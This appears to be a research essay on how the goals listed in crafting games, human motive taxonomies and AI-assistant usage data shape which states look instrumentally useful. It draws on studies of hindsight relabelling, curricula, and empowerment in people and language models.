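A resource, such as the iron pickaxe in Crafter, is useful as a means only for goals that require it. Turner and colleagues call an action instrumental to an objective if it helps achieve that objective, and *convergently instrumental* if it helps with a range of objectives. Proposing the goal of simply having iron makes the proposer look acquisitive, but it does not make iron instrumentally useful.

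The measures above do not make this distinction. Suppose "be in the workshop" is itself a goal. It is worth 1 to a player already there and 0.81 to one in the meadow, two steps away, so its gap is 0.19, larger than that of any tool. If it were the only goal, the workshop would rank first with a common share of 100%, although it would be useful only for being there. To test whether a state is broadly useful, one should therefore recalculate the gap without the goals that the state satisfies by itself. POWER partly corrects for this by subtracting the reward for the current state.

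A goal can have one thing as its end and require another as a means. The goal "have one stone" has stone as its end, but it also makes a wooden pickaxe useful, because a player cannot mine stone without one.

Of the 136 goals in the Craftax-Classic list, 54 are to hold an exact amount, from one to nine, of wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds or saplings, so 40% of uniform draws give a material goal. Another six are to own a particular pickaxe or sword, and the remaining 76 are to stand next to something. A wooden pickaxe is a means to 36 of the 54 material goals, all except those for wood and saplings. An iron pickaxe is a means only to the nine diamond goals, which the agent described above never achieved. In that agent's experience, the iron pickaxe therefore had no instrumental value, even though many of the goals are to acquire things.

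When a goal is an exact amount, having more is not always better. In the full game, the agent succeeded 81% of the time when asked for exactly two arrows but only 1% when asked for exactly one, probably because the game makes arrows in pairs. A large stock of arrows would not help with either goal unless the player could get rid of the surplus.

### When the goals change the agent

So far the per-goal gaps have stayed fixed while the prior changed. For an agent that is still learning, the prior also affects what it can do, and so the gaps change as well. Write d₀ for the gaps of an agent trained on the uniform prior and d₁ for those of an agent trained on q. The total change in the value gap is then

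the sum of (q(g) − 1/N) × d₀(g) + the sum of q(g) × (d₁(g) − d₀(g)).

The first sum is the covariance term. The second is the effect of different training, and its sign is hard to predict. Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals. For a standard learner, larger subsets lowered the average success rate, since each goal got less practice. But they raised success at making a stone pickaxe, apparently because they contained easier goals that led the agent towards it. So goals with no gap of their own can widen the gap for other goals by helping the agent learn to achieve them.

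At the start of each episode, the program drew a goal uniformly from those the agent had already achieved at least once, perhaps by accident. Drawing from the whole list instead made little difference in Craftax-Classic but made every method considerably worse in the full game. The restriction removes impossible goals and so undoes the dilution they cause. It also removes difficult goals that a well-equipped player could achieve, until the agent has achieved them once.

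### Hindsight relabelling

Storing an attempt again under a goal that the agent happened to achieve, or *hindsight relabelling*, also changes the mix of goals.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the new goals on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck and picking up a box. The best way used states that the arm reached later in the same episode, with four or eight relabelled copies for every original, so the original goals made up only a fifth or a ninth of the stored data. Results got worse beyond eight copies because too little of the original data remained.

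With k relabelled copies for each original, the effective goal distribution is 1/(k + 1) the proposer's goals and k/(k + 1) the goals the agent happens to reach. Suppose that a proposer puts 80% of its probability on tools, but early in training only 5% of the goals the agent reaches are tools. With four copies, the tools' share of the training data is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, the same as under a uniform prior over the 20 goals, so the data no longer show the proposer's preference. The preference reappears as the agent improves. Once half of the goals it reaches are tools, their share is 56%. Andrychowicz and colleagues likewise note that relabelled goals get harder during training.

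*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) draws the same distinction between the goals an agent receives, whose distribution is given in advance, and the relabelled ones, which come from the states it visits. In *Hindsight Planner*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat the mismatch as a defect because a policy trained on the relabelled goals may do less well on the intended ones. Their argument is strongest when data are scarce. Their own method keeps the original goal, so the distribution of goals does not change, and uses a language model to add the missing steps to the failed attempt. For example, when a household robot that should wash a pan and put it away leaves it in the coffee machine, the model adds turning off the tap, picking up the pan and putting it on the dining table.

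Relabelling need not distort the value of any single goal. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that the correct goal-conditioned values remain a stable solution of the learning procedure if every action has a certain outcome and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. Under these conditions, relabelling still changes how much practice each goal gets.

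When outcomes depend on chance, relabelling can also change the values a learner arrives at. Blier and Ollivier add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling counts each jump as a good way of reaching the state where it happened to land. If the jump is equally likely to land on each of 20 equally likely goals, it reaches the intended one 5% of the time. With four relabelled copies of each jump added, it succeeds in 81% of the stored samples for any given goal. Blier and Ollivier prove that the learner will overestimate the jump, and in their experiments it learned always to jump. Relabelling alone can therefore make a gamble look broadly useful to a learner. *USHER* (2022) corrects the error by reweighting the samples. In one of its tests, the corrected values soon settled at the true expected reward, while ordinary relabelling overestimated it.

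### Failures, all-goals learning and curricula

Many systems keep only successful attempts, which multiplies each goal's weight by its success rate. Suppose a proposer puts 80% of its probability on tool goals, and the agent succeeds at a quarter of those but at all of the outdoor goals. Tool goals then make up only half of the successful attempts. The outdoor goals are nearer the meadow, and the workshop has the higher average value only when tool goals make up more than 54% of the total, so the meadow leads by 0.012 instead of trailing by 0.083.

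Dropping failures also hides differences between states. If a player makes a tool in nine out of ten attempts from the workshop and one out of ten from the meadow, the remaining records contain only successes from both places. Relabelling the failures keeps more of the data but still changes the balance of successes and failures. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes building a store of written advice for language-model agents from their past attempts. Relabelling raised the share of successes in its data from half to about two thirds.

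A learner can also learn about every goal at once. The main method of Matthews and colleagues updates its estimates for all 512 goals after every step, regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing. The proposer's prior then doesn't directly affect how much weight each goal gets in learning, but it still determines where the agent goes and what it sees. In one case, this method learned from accidental successes how to get a piece of coal. A second network, which trained only on the goals it was given, then learned to get coal reliably, though it never got any on its own.

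Other systems change the prior as training proceeds. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose tasks depend on their current abilities. One common rule gives more weight to tasks with high *learnability*, the success rate multiplied by the failure rate. Learnability is highest for tasks the agent solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. For the Craftax-Classic agent, this rule would give "have five pieces of coal" (41% success) about twelve times the weight of "have one piece of coal" (98%). Collecting diamonds would get no weight. As the agent improved, weight would shift to goals further along the tech tree, so having a particular tool could look broadly useful while the agent was learning the goals that need it, and less so once the agent had mastered them.

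The same rule can thus give two agents quite different goals, and rules also differ from one another. Prioritised Level Replay is a method that prioritises tasks where the agent did better than it expected. In the most complex physics puzzles that Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested, it kept giving high priority to tasks with low learnability, and agents rarely solved the tasks they were practising.

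*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes a further danger of curricula that change how often chance events occur. Suppose the workshop is locked on most days and the player can't tell in advance. If the curriculum favours days when it is open, the player will learn that the trip is worthwhile, but on ordinary days it won't be. The paper's remedy is to adjust the training data to match the true frequencies, while the curriculum still chooses what to practise.

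Learned values can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the goals. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that, in the most complex puzzles, the ranking of states by predicted value agreed less and less with the returns the agent went on to get. They kept the two rankings much closer by limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it represented values, without changing the curriculum rule. A researcher who uses a trained network to compare the workshop and the meadow should therefore also start the agent in each place and measure what it achieves.

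## The goals people write down, in crafting games and elsewhere

The gap in value between two states depends on how often each goal comes up and how much more the better state helps with it. If the goals are listed, we can count how often each kind appears. In a crafting game, the recipes also show which goals require a given tool. Crafter's list of goals is short enough to check entry by entry.

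### Crafter's 22 achievements

Seven of the achievements are for collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling or a drink of water. Six are for making a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron. Four are for placing a table, a furnace, a stone or a plant. The other five are for eating a cow, eating a ripe plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton and waking up after sleep.

By their wording, 13 of the 22 goals are about collecting things or making tools. The rules that Hafner sets out show which possessions are useful for other goals. A table requires wood, and the player can make wooden tools only near a table. Mining stone or coal requires a wooden pickaxe, mining iron requires a stone one, and mining a diamond requires an iron one. The counts below come from following these chains to the end.

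| Item | Other achievements that require it |
|---|---|
| Wood | 13 |
| Table | 12 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 10 |
| Stone | 8 |
| Stone pickaxe | 4 |
| Coal, iron or a furnace | 3 each |
| Sapling | 2 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 |
| Diamond, or any sword | 0 |

Of the 22 achievements, 14 involve wood, including collecting wood itself. The most useful items are easy to get, and a player gets them in the first few minutes. Diamond is the hardest material to get, and no other achievement on the list requires it.

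Most of this concentration comes from the recipes. Only three of the achievements have wood in their names, and only one of those is for a wooden pickaxe. If Hafner had let players collect stone and coal with their bare hands, the list would have the same 22 entries, but the number that require a wooden pickaxe would fall from ten to zero, because players could go straight to a stone one.

Hafner also wrote the recipes, so a person's choices lie behind the concentration either way. But the list of achievements involves little choice, because it covers nearly everything the game allows apart from walking about. Crafter has 17 actions, and five of them are moving or doing nothing. There is an achievement for each of the ten actions that place or make something, and one for sleeping. The other 11 achievements cover the things a player can collect, eat or defeat with the one remaining action,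 which is all-purpose. Hafner's taste for tools influenced which actions the game has, but hardly affected which of them count as achievements.

Leaving goals out can matter as much as adding them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) removes the survival part of Crafter for its experiments and keeps 15 tasks. These include all 14 tasks that involve wood, ten of which require a wooden pickaxe. The other task is collecting a drink. Although no tool goals were added, the share of goals requiring a wooden pickaxe rises from 10/22 (45%) to 10/15 (67%).

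In a simplified case, holding a wooden pickaxe adds the same amount, d, to the value of every goal that requires one and nothing to the others. If a fraction p of the goals require it, the value gap is p × d. The common share, which measures how much of the difference between two states is the same for all goals, is (pd)² / (pd²) = p. Under a uniform prior over the 22 achievements, the gap is 0.45d and the common share is 45%. Over the 15 tasks, which leave out survival, they rise to 0.67d and 67%.

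Counting only strict requirements probably understates how useful the pickaxe is in the full game. When Hafner trained a program called DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, it learned to dig caves and close the entrances with stones, which kept zombies out at night. A pickaxe therefore helps a player wake up safely, even though the rules don't require stone for sleeping.

### From the list to what players achieve

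Hafner also recorded 100 episodes by five expert players, who knew the rules and had practised for several hours. They made a wooden pickaxe in every episode but a wooden sword in only 45, although both require the same material and the same table. One would expect this if people make tools mainly to achieve other goals.

Weighting each achievement by how often the experts unlocked it only slightly lowers the share that required a wooden pickaxe, from 45% of the list to about 42%. The share falls much further for learning agents. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, had the highest score of the three programs that Hafner trained with rewards for a million steps. Only about 11% of the achievements it unlocked in that time required a wooden pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 60% of episodes, collected stone in 43% and coal in 15%, and never collected iron.

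Like the Craftax-Classic agent, DreamerV2 still cannot reach most of the goals that make a pickaxe useful. Collecting wood, placing a table, collecting and planting saplings, drinking and waking up make up about two thirds of what it unlocked. The experts' figures suggest how that mix would change if the agent kept improving.

### MineDojo's three thousand tasks

Minecraft has far more items than Crafter, so lists of Minecraft tasks are longer. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes more than 3,000 tasks for training and testing agents. About half are *programmatic* tasks, where a program can check the state of the game to determine whether the agent has succeeded. The others are *creative* tasks, which have no clear test of success. These counts come from the project's documentation, *Benchmarking Suite*.

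| Kind of task | How people produced it | Number | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Templates | 895 | 28% |
| Combat | Templates | 471 | 15% |
| Tech tree | Templates | 213 | 7% |
| Survival | Templates | 2 | 0.1% |
| Creative | From YouTube tutorials | 1,042 | 33% |
| Creative | Generated with GPT-3 | 302 | 10% |
| Creative | Written by hand | 216 | 7% |

(One more task, defeating the Ender dragon, brings the total to 3,142.)

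In harvest tasks, the agent has to obtain materials, food and other items. In tech tree tasks, it has to craft and use tools, weapons or armour. These two types make up 70% of the programmatic tasks but only 35% of the whole suite.

The 70% figure depends heavily on how the tasks are counted. Fan and colleagues wrote templates and combined target items with starting inventories and conditions such as terrain and weather, leaving out impossible combinations. Getting wool, for example, appears in at least four versions, with or without shears and with or without a sheep nearby. A uniform draw from the list therefore favours the goals with the most variants. If a researcher first drew one of the four programmatic categories and then a task within it, harvesting and the tech tree would together come up half the time, and survival would come up a quarter of the time instead of about once in 800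 draws.

Two variants of a MineDojo task can share a goal and differ only in the agent's starting state. The difference between an agent's results on "harvest wool" with and without shears is the per-goal gap for having shears. MineDojo therefore provides some of the measurements needed to calculate value gaps, though the variants were designed to vary the difficulty.

Providing equipment also changes what an agent can learn. The combat tasks start the agent with weapons and armour, such as an iron sword and a shield. An agent trained only on these tasks has no reason to learn that gathering iron beforehand is useful, even though iron makes it a better fighter. The tech tree tasks do reward toolmaking, but the agent gets only 1 point for obtaining the target item and 10 for using it.

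### Building things in Minecraft

The creative tasks are quite different. Fan and colleagues give examples such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, racing on a pig and growing a cactus up to the sky. Most of their examples are construction projects, in which materials are a means to the goal and sometimes a very important one. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, proposed building a replica of the Eiffel Tower out of iron blocks. Each block takes nine ingots, so a player with a large store of iron is far ahead. In Minecraft's creative mode, however, blocks are free, so a store of iron gives no advantage.

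The two halves of the suite differ partly because of people's taste and partly because of how tasks are checked. A few lines of code can check whether an agent has eight bones in its inventory. Checking whether a house looks haunted is much harder, and Fan and colleagues used a model trained on YouTube videos of Minecraft to score such tasks. A researcher who needs reliable automatic rewards will therefore end up with many goals about inventories, regardless of how interesting people find them.

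Each source of creative tasks has its own bias, too. The YouTube tasks came from playlists of Minecraft tutorials and guides, from which people picked suitable videos. Players make tutorials about things that need explaining, so this method favours elaborate projects over picking flowers or chopping wood. GPT-3's tasks came from a prompt that gave examples of tasks people had written or found and asked for more "creative tasks". They show that the model could continue such a list, but they are poor evidence of what a language model would suggest if free to suggest anything.

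Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, criticise the suite on other grounds. Entries 699 and 1236 both ask for a portal to the Nether, another of the game's worlds, so a uniform draw picks that goal at least twice as often as one that appears once. Zheng and colleagues also consider many of the creative tasks unsolvable even for people. One of their examples is a working calculator made of redstone, the game's equivalent of electrical wiring. Players have built these, but most agents can't, and including a goal that an agent always fails shrinks every value gap.

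Their own collection has 3,452 basic tasks in 11 categories. They took some from earlier benchmarks and the Minecraft wiki, and thought up others with the help of experts and language models. They also generated tasks from the game's data, so that any item a player can craft could become a crafting task. This last method is close to a uniform prior over craftable items, so it would fill a list with acquisition goals even if the person using it had no preference for acquisition.

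Yet those goals do not necessarily make basic tools look useful, because a language model sets up the world before each test so that the agent has what it needs. An agent that has to mine diamonds may start with an iron pickaxe in its inventory and diamond ore close by, so it can skip the preparatory steps. The same goal in Crafter gives an agent a reason to value wood, because reaching it requires wood, a table, three pickaxes and a furnace.

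### Games invented in a child's bedroom

Evidence from crafting games makes it hard to separate people's preferences from the games' recipes. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied goals in a setting without recipes. They built a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other everyday objects, let people try things out in it, and asked them to propose a single-player game with a way of keeping score. The participants proposed 98 games.

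Most of the games involve throwing, stacking or placing objects. Typical games are throwing balls into a bin and building a tower of blocks. People matched actions to objects sensibly, proposing to throw balls far more often than any other object and using blocks for stacking. A few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Each program specifies what the player has to do and how to score the game, and some also specify when the game ends or how to arrange the room beforehand. They then counted the structures that make up these programs, ignoring which object was involved, so holding a ball and holding a block counted as the same structure. Of 126 structures, the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. The three most common are enough to describe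 throwing a ball into a bin.

People's goals are therefore far from uniform here, but the clustering has little to do with gathering resources. In these games, a ball is something to throw, and the toys are already in the room, so nobody needs to collect them first. An agent trained on these games would still probably learn to value having a ball within reach, because so many of the games involve throwing one. That makes having a ball nearby a broadly useful state in a modest sense, even though owning balls isn't a goal.

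The study also contains a rough comparison with random goals. Davidson and colleagues made corrupted copies of the human games by replacing parts of the programs at random, then trained a scoring function to tell the originals from the copies. The function uses 89 features of a program, such as whether any part is redundant, how closely the parts of the goal are connected and whether people playing in the room had managed anything similar. On this account, human goals differ from random ones because they make sense and are physically possible. Since the researchers did not set out to measure acquisition, the scoring function can't be used to tell whether people favour acquisition. But it suggests that much of the difference between people's goals and random ones would exist even if people had no interest in resources.

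Coherence also matters to people rating games. Davidson and colleagues used the scoring function to generate new games, then had 100 people rate some of them alongside real ones. Ratings did not differ significantly between the real games and generated games of a similar type. But people rated generated games of types that no participant had invented as less human-like, less fun and harder to understand than the real ones. One of these combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks without connecting the two into a single game.

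The instructions also shaped these results. Someone asked to invent a game with a score is unlikely to suggest napping or tidying up, although both are reasonable goals in a bedroom. The games show what people find fun to do with toys, which is only a small part of what they want.

### What people want from life

Psychologists have tried to list human motives more generally. Chulef, Read and Walsh published a taxonomy of 135 motives in 2001. A later version, *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (Talevich, Read and colleagues, 2017), draws 161 motives from about a century of psychological writing. The researchers gathered judgements of how similar the motives are to one another and used cluster analysis to group them. The three broadest groups are meaning, communion and agency.

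One level down there are nine clusters: mastery and competence, financial and occupational success, morality and virtue, religion and spirituality, self-actualisation, avoidance, social relations, family, and health. People who judge the similarity of human motives keep skill and money apart, and a uniform draw over the nine clusters would pick one of those two only 22% of the time.

The 22% is a share of the kinds of motive in the taxonomy, and each kind counts once, however common it is. The figure therefore doesn't show how often people pursue money or skill. Like any share under a uniform prior, it also depends on how finely someone has divided the categories.

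Finding broadly useful states also requires knowing whether achieving one goal helps with another. Crafter's tech tree shows this, for example that collecting stone requires a pickaxe, but a taxonomy shows only which motives resemble each other. Money may help someone to stay healthy, support a family or give to charity, although these belong to quite different clusters. Health is an even clearer case, because a healthy person is better placed to do nearly everything else on the list. Few people would call staying healthy an acquisition goal, so someone who counted only the motives concerned with money and skill would miss it.

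### What people ask AI assistants to do

Requests to AI assistants are a different record of what people want, because companies can count how often each kind occurs. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises a study that sorted millions of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with schoolwork, made up about 29% of messages. Seeking information had grown from 14% to 24%, while writing had fallen from 36%. Together, these three topics accounted for nearly 80%. Computer programming made up 4.2%, according to the newsletter forklightning.

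OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading topics in 2026. Requests involving images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April. People evidently ask for more of something once they think the assistant can do it well. Similarly, people don't ask for Minecraft items that the game doesn't contain.

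The share of these requests that aim to acquire something depends on what counts as acquisition. Tutoring makes up about 10% of messages and is clearly about gaining skills. If information counts as a resource, requests for it add another 24%, for a total of about a third. Writing is harder to classify, since a job application serves someone's income and a birthday poem generally doesn't. None of the three main topics is about acquisition in the way that collecting iron is.

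If a pupil asks for help with fractions, the pupil becomes more capable, but the assistant only has to explain. An agent trained on such requests has no particular reason to gather anything for itself. Some states would still be better for it than others. An assistant with web access, for example, can answer more of the requests for information, which are about a quarter of the total. Web access would therefore have a higher average value than no web access, even if no user ever asked the assistant to obtain it.

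The mix of requests varies with the time and the product. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that requests to Claude for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. and requests for recipes around 6 p.m. Tax questions surged just before the American filing deadline, and personal use rises at weekends. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up a smaller share of use than in November 2025, so requests had become more varied.

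OpenAI's usage data also have gaps. They extend to September 2026 but exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and the company says they probably understate business and technical use. This could matter a good deal here, because writing software is often a way of building tools. Conversations with assistants also cover only the parts of people's lives that assistants can help with. For example, someone who wants to see more of an old friend will usually phone the friend rather than consult an assistant.

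### Favouring acquisition compared with what?

The table compares the wording of different goal lists for the games by counting goals to collect or hold materials and goals to make or own tools. For MineDojo, it uses the harvest and tech tree categories. The Craftax-Classic goals are the 136 that Matthews and colleagues used in their version of Crafter.

| List | Acquisition and toolmaking goals | Share |
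|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all achievements | 13 of 22 | 59% |
| Crafter without survival | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Craftax-Classic | 60 of 136 | 44% |
| Craftax-Classic, each material counted once | 12 of 88 | 14% |
| MineDojo, programmatic tasks | 1,108 of 1,581 | 70% |
| MineDojo, all tasks | at least 1,108 of 3,142 | 35% |

(The last figure is a minimum because some creative tasks, such as making an automated mining machine, are also about acquiring things.)

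Crafter's achievements put more weight on acquisition than a uniform prior over the Craftax-Classic goals does, and the difference is much larger if each material counts once instead of nine times. Most of the difference comes from the 76 Craftax-Classic goals of standing next to something, such as a tree or a table. Crafter has no achievements of this kind. People who write achievements tend to pick events that change the world or the player's inventory, and in a crafting game most such events involve materials. Crafter's achievements put about the same weight on acquisition as a uniform prior over the game's kinds of interaction, because the achievements and the kinds of interaction are nearly the same set.

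The wording of goals is also a poor guide to how much a tool matters. In the Craftax-Classic list, at least 40 of the 136 goals (29%) require a wooden pickaxe, compared with 45% of Crafter's achievements. Of the 60 acquisition and toolmaking goals in that list, 20 do not require one. In Crafter, placing a stone or a furnace requires a pickaxe, although neither achievement is worded as collecting or toolmaking.

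A uniform set of goals for comparison is much harder to find outside the games. Davidson and colleagues' programming language defines a rough one, since a computer can assemble random programs in it, though most would be nonsense. Nobody can list every possible life goal or every possible message to a chatbot. Money and skill take up two of nine clusters, and a tenth of messages ask for tutoring, but there is no neutral baseline for judging whether these shares are high or low.

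A researcher can still calculate a value gap under the goal frequencies that people produce, because the calculation doesn't require a uniform prior. But the researcher also needs to know how much a given state helps with each request, and usage statistics sorted by topic don't show that. For example, two messages filed under practical guidance might ask for a workout plan and for a way to fix a leaking tap, and a toolbox helps only with the tap.

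## What people and language models pursue when no goal is set

The goals people propose when asked may differ from what they pursue when nobody asks. Researchers have studied the latter by letting people play games with no stated objective and checking whether their choices increase their empowerment, or control over what happens next. People seem to favour broadly useful things, but that is weak evidence that their goals are unusually acquisitive.

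### Playing Crafter with no objective

Lidayan and colleagues showed children and adults a short video about the controls, then let them play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without telling them what the game was for. The researchers recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum but analyzed only 26, aged 8 to 12, because the controls were too hard for the younger ones. The analysis also includes 24 adults aged 18 to 25 from the Berkeley campus. None of the participants had seen Crafter before, but most of the children and about half of the adults had played Minecraft. On average, the children took over 1,300 actions each and the adults over 2,700.

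For comparison, the researchers trained three types of agent, 13 of each, for a million steps. The first type earned rewards for unlocking achievements, the second (NovelD) for moving from familiar situations into new ones, and the third (APT) for visiting a wide variety of situations. Another set of agents acted at random.

The adults explored more than NovelD and APT by every measure. They also unlocked about as many achievements per episode as the agents that were rewarded for them. The children did about as well as NovelD, except that they covered more of the map. Players have to eat and drink to stay alive, but they don't have to make tools, so those who moved along the tech tree chose to. They couldn't reach the end of the tree because the researchers had removed five of the most advanced actions to fit the controls on a gamepad.

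Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities for each player. *Entropy* is high when a player spends time in many different situations. *Information gain* is high when a player keeps trying actions that are new in that situation. The third is empowerment. Among adults, all three rose with the scores based on achievements. Among children, entropy and empowerment did, but information gain did not. A child can gain a lot of information by trying every button everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing. (In their 2025 preprint, Lidayan and colleagues had reported no link between information gain and progress for people in general, so the adult result is new.)

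### Does more empowerment mean that players want it?

The researchers write that empowerment, among other things, appeared to drive human performance. But their data are correlational, and the way they calculate empowerment makes it likely to rise as a player progresses, whatever the player wants.

They describe a situation by the object in front of the player, the contents of the inventory and any rise in health, food, water or energy since the last step. Walking doesn't count as an action. For each situation, they use the player's own record to estimate how predictably each action led to its result, and calculate the empowerment there in bits. They treat the result of any action the player never tried as completely random. They then add up the bits over all situations.

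The score is a sum over situations, so it grows with the number of situations in which a player has done something. If a player tries one action in a situation and always gets the same result, that action has a predictable result and the untried actions have random ones. These two kinds of result are easy to tell apart, so the situation adds close to 1 bit to the score, even if the action did nothing. A player who tries one action in each of 100 situations would therefore score nearly 100 bits. A player who learns four different effects in each of ten situations would score at most 10 × log₂ 5, or about 23 bits, because each situation has five kinds of result, counting the random one. Yet the second player seems to have learned more about controlling the game.

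In Crafter, progress creates new situations because the description of each situation includes the player's inventory. Someone who collects five pieces of wood passes through at least five different inventories, and each new material multiplies the possible combinations. Longer play also gives a player more chances to raise both the empowerment score and the number of achievements. Lidayan and colleagues found that empowerment rose steadily throughout play, and faster among players with high entropy, as one would expect if the score partly counts situations.

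NovelD, an agent rewarded for novelty, had more empowerment than the children, and the agents trained on achievements did not score significantly lower than NovelD. This shows that an agent can score highly on empowerment while pursuing something else. The researchers did not train any agents on empowerment itself because it requires too much computation at that scale. So nobody can yet check whether an agent that seeks control plays more like a person.

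People may also want control in order to learn. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, found that children and adults pay attention to controllability and variability when they intervene to learn what causes what. For example, a child who keeps pressing the button that works may be trying to understand the game.

### Goals that players say aloud

Some players talked to themselves, and their remarks are more direct evidence of their goals. Lidayan and colleagues recorded the 17 children and 23 adults who agreed to be recorded, and used GPT-3.5 to label each remark as expressing a goal, a question, both or neither. Among those who made at least five remarks, 21% of the children's remarks expressed goals, compared with 10% of the adults'. Questions made up 12 to 13% of remarks in both groups.

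Among the ten children who made enough remarks to analyze, those who voiced goals in a larger share of their remarks also tended to earn more achievements per episode (correlation 0.80). The share of questions showed no such correlation. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.95, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. They note that the cause could run either way, since children who are keener to explore may announce more goals.

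Most of the published examples are about getting things, such as "I need meat!" and "I wanna get the tree". But the researchers chose them as illustrations and did not count how many goals were about resources. Their instructions to GPT-3.5 also used a call for more wood as the example of a goal, which may have made the model more likely to recognise goals of that kind.

Counting the children's spoken goals would be a fairly small job because the transcripts are public. If, say, 80% of them were about collecting materials or making tools, that would be well above the 59% for a uniform draw from Crafter's 22 achievements. But the count would miss goals the children don't say aloud. A child picking up wood for the tenth time, for example, may no longer mention it.

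### Choosing ingredients in Little Alchemy 2

Looking at single choices also avoids the problem with totals. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks et al., 2023) does this with Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example. There are 720 elements, and 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no external rewards. The data cover 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players over three weeks in 2019.

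Here the empowerment of an element is the number of different elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to one, a UFO. This count is simpler than a channel capacity, and it ranks elements in the same order as a uniform prior over goals would. If each of the 720 elements is equally likely to be the player's next goal, and the player has every other ingredient, having a human puts 83 of the 720 goals (about 12%) within one step, while having an alien puts only one (about 0.1%) within one step.

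Players don't know the recipes, so they have to rely on common sense. Brändle and colleagues approximated it with two neural networks that used the meanings of the elements' names. One predicted whether a combination would work, and the other predicted what it would produce. A combination scored highly if it was likely to work and likely to produce something with many uses.

For each attempt, the researchers paired the combination the player chose with one drawn at random from those the player could have tried. They then fitted a model to predict the player's choice from the differences between the two. The best model in their main comparison combined empowerment (weight 0.38) and *uncertainty*, a preference for elements the player had rarely used (weight 0.22).

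| Comparison | Weight of empowerment |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.38 |
| Also allowing for recently used elements | 0.40 |
| Chosen and random combinations both work or both fail | 0.08 |
| Predicted success as a separate factor | 0.12 |
| Smaller version with ordinary names | 0.30 |
| Same version with meaningless names | −0.05 |

A combination that fails produces nothing to use in later combinations, so a player who cares only about success will also seem to care about empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues removed this overlap, the weight of empowerment was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but still clearly above zero. (They also measured empowerment differently in these checks, so the exact ratio to 0.38 means little.) Most of what looks like a preference for useful ingredients may therefore be a preference for combinations that work.

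The evidence on when people stop playing is harder to explain in this way. Players were more likely to continue if they had recently made elements with many uses, but recent successes in themselves made them less likely to continue. Perhaps people carry on when they can see plenty of things to do next.

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which about 100 people played a smaller version with recognisable elements, and about 100 others played the same version with scrambled pictures and invented names such as "Froint". The first group found 89 elements on average, and the second found 28. Without meaningful names, players showed no preference for empowerment. Brändle and colleagues describe the drive as eliminated, but the players may have been unable to act on it, because they couldn't guess from the name whether "Froint" combines with many things or with none.

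Both groups earned ten cents for each new element, so versatile ingredients helped them make money. Players of the original game were not paid, but anyone who wants to collect many elements has much the same reason to prefer versatile ones. Brändle and colleagues also name goal-setting as a rival explanation. Someone who wants to make a solar cell will take a different route from someone who wants to make chicken soup, but both may make versatile ingredients along the way.

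### Language models at the same game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had five language models play Little Alchemy 2 and compared them with the same 29,493 people. For each attempt, they gave the model the rules, its inventory and its earlier attempts. They told the models to discover new elements, so the models had a set goal, unlike the people in Crafter.

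| Player | Average number of elements within 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The two best models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A later version of the paper added DeepSeek-R1. Even that model, the newest of the five, dates from January 2025, so the table doesn't show how today's models would do.

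The human average would be higher if everyone had made 500 attempts, but nine out of ten people stopped earlier, and the average player made 158. People found about one element for every three attempts, similar to o1's rate over the full 500. o1 still did much better, because it kept up that rate as its inventory grew and new elements became harder to find. GPT-4o made many more attempts than most people but found fewer elements.

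Pan and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to empowerment. Most models' weights were close to zero, well below people's, and only o1's was higher. Increasing the randomness of the models' answers made them try more neglected elements but didn't raise their empowerment weights.

Each element's empowerment score started from Brändle and colleagues' estimate, then rose whenever the element helped to make something new and fell after a failure. A player who keeps using ingredients that have just worked will therefore seem to seek empowerment. This could account for part of o1's high empowerment weight, since o1 succeeded so often.

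The low weights of the other models may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of interest. GPT-4o found 43 elements instead of 35 when its instructions included hints, such as a reminder that a wider variety of elements can open up new possibilities, but the improvement was not statistically significant. If a model plays badly even after being told what to aim for, its choices can't show what it would aim for by itself.

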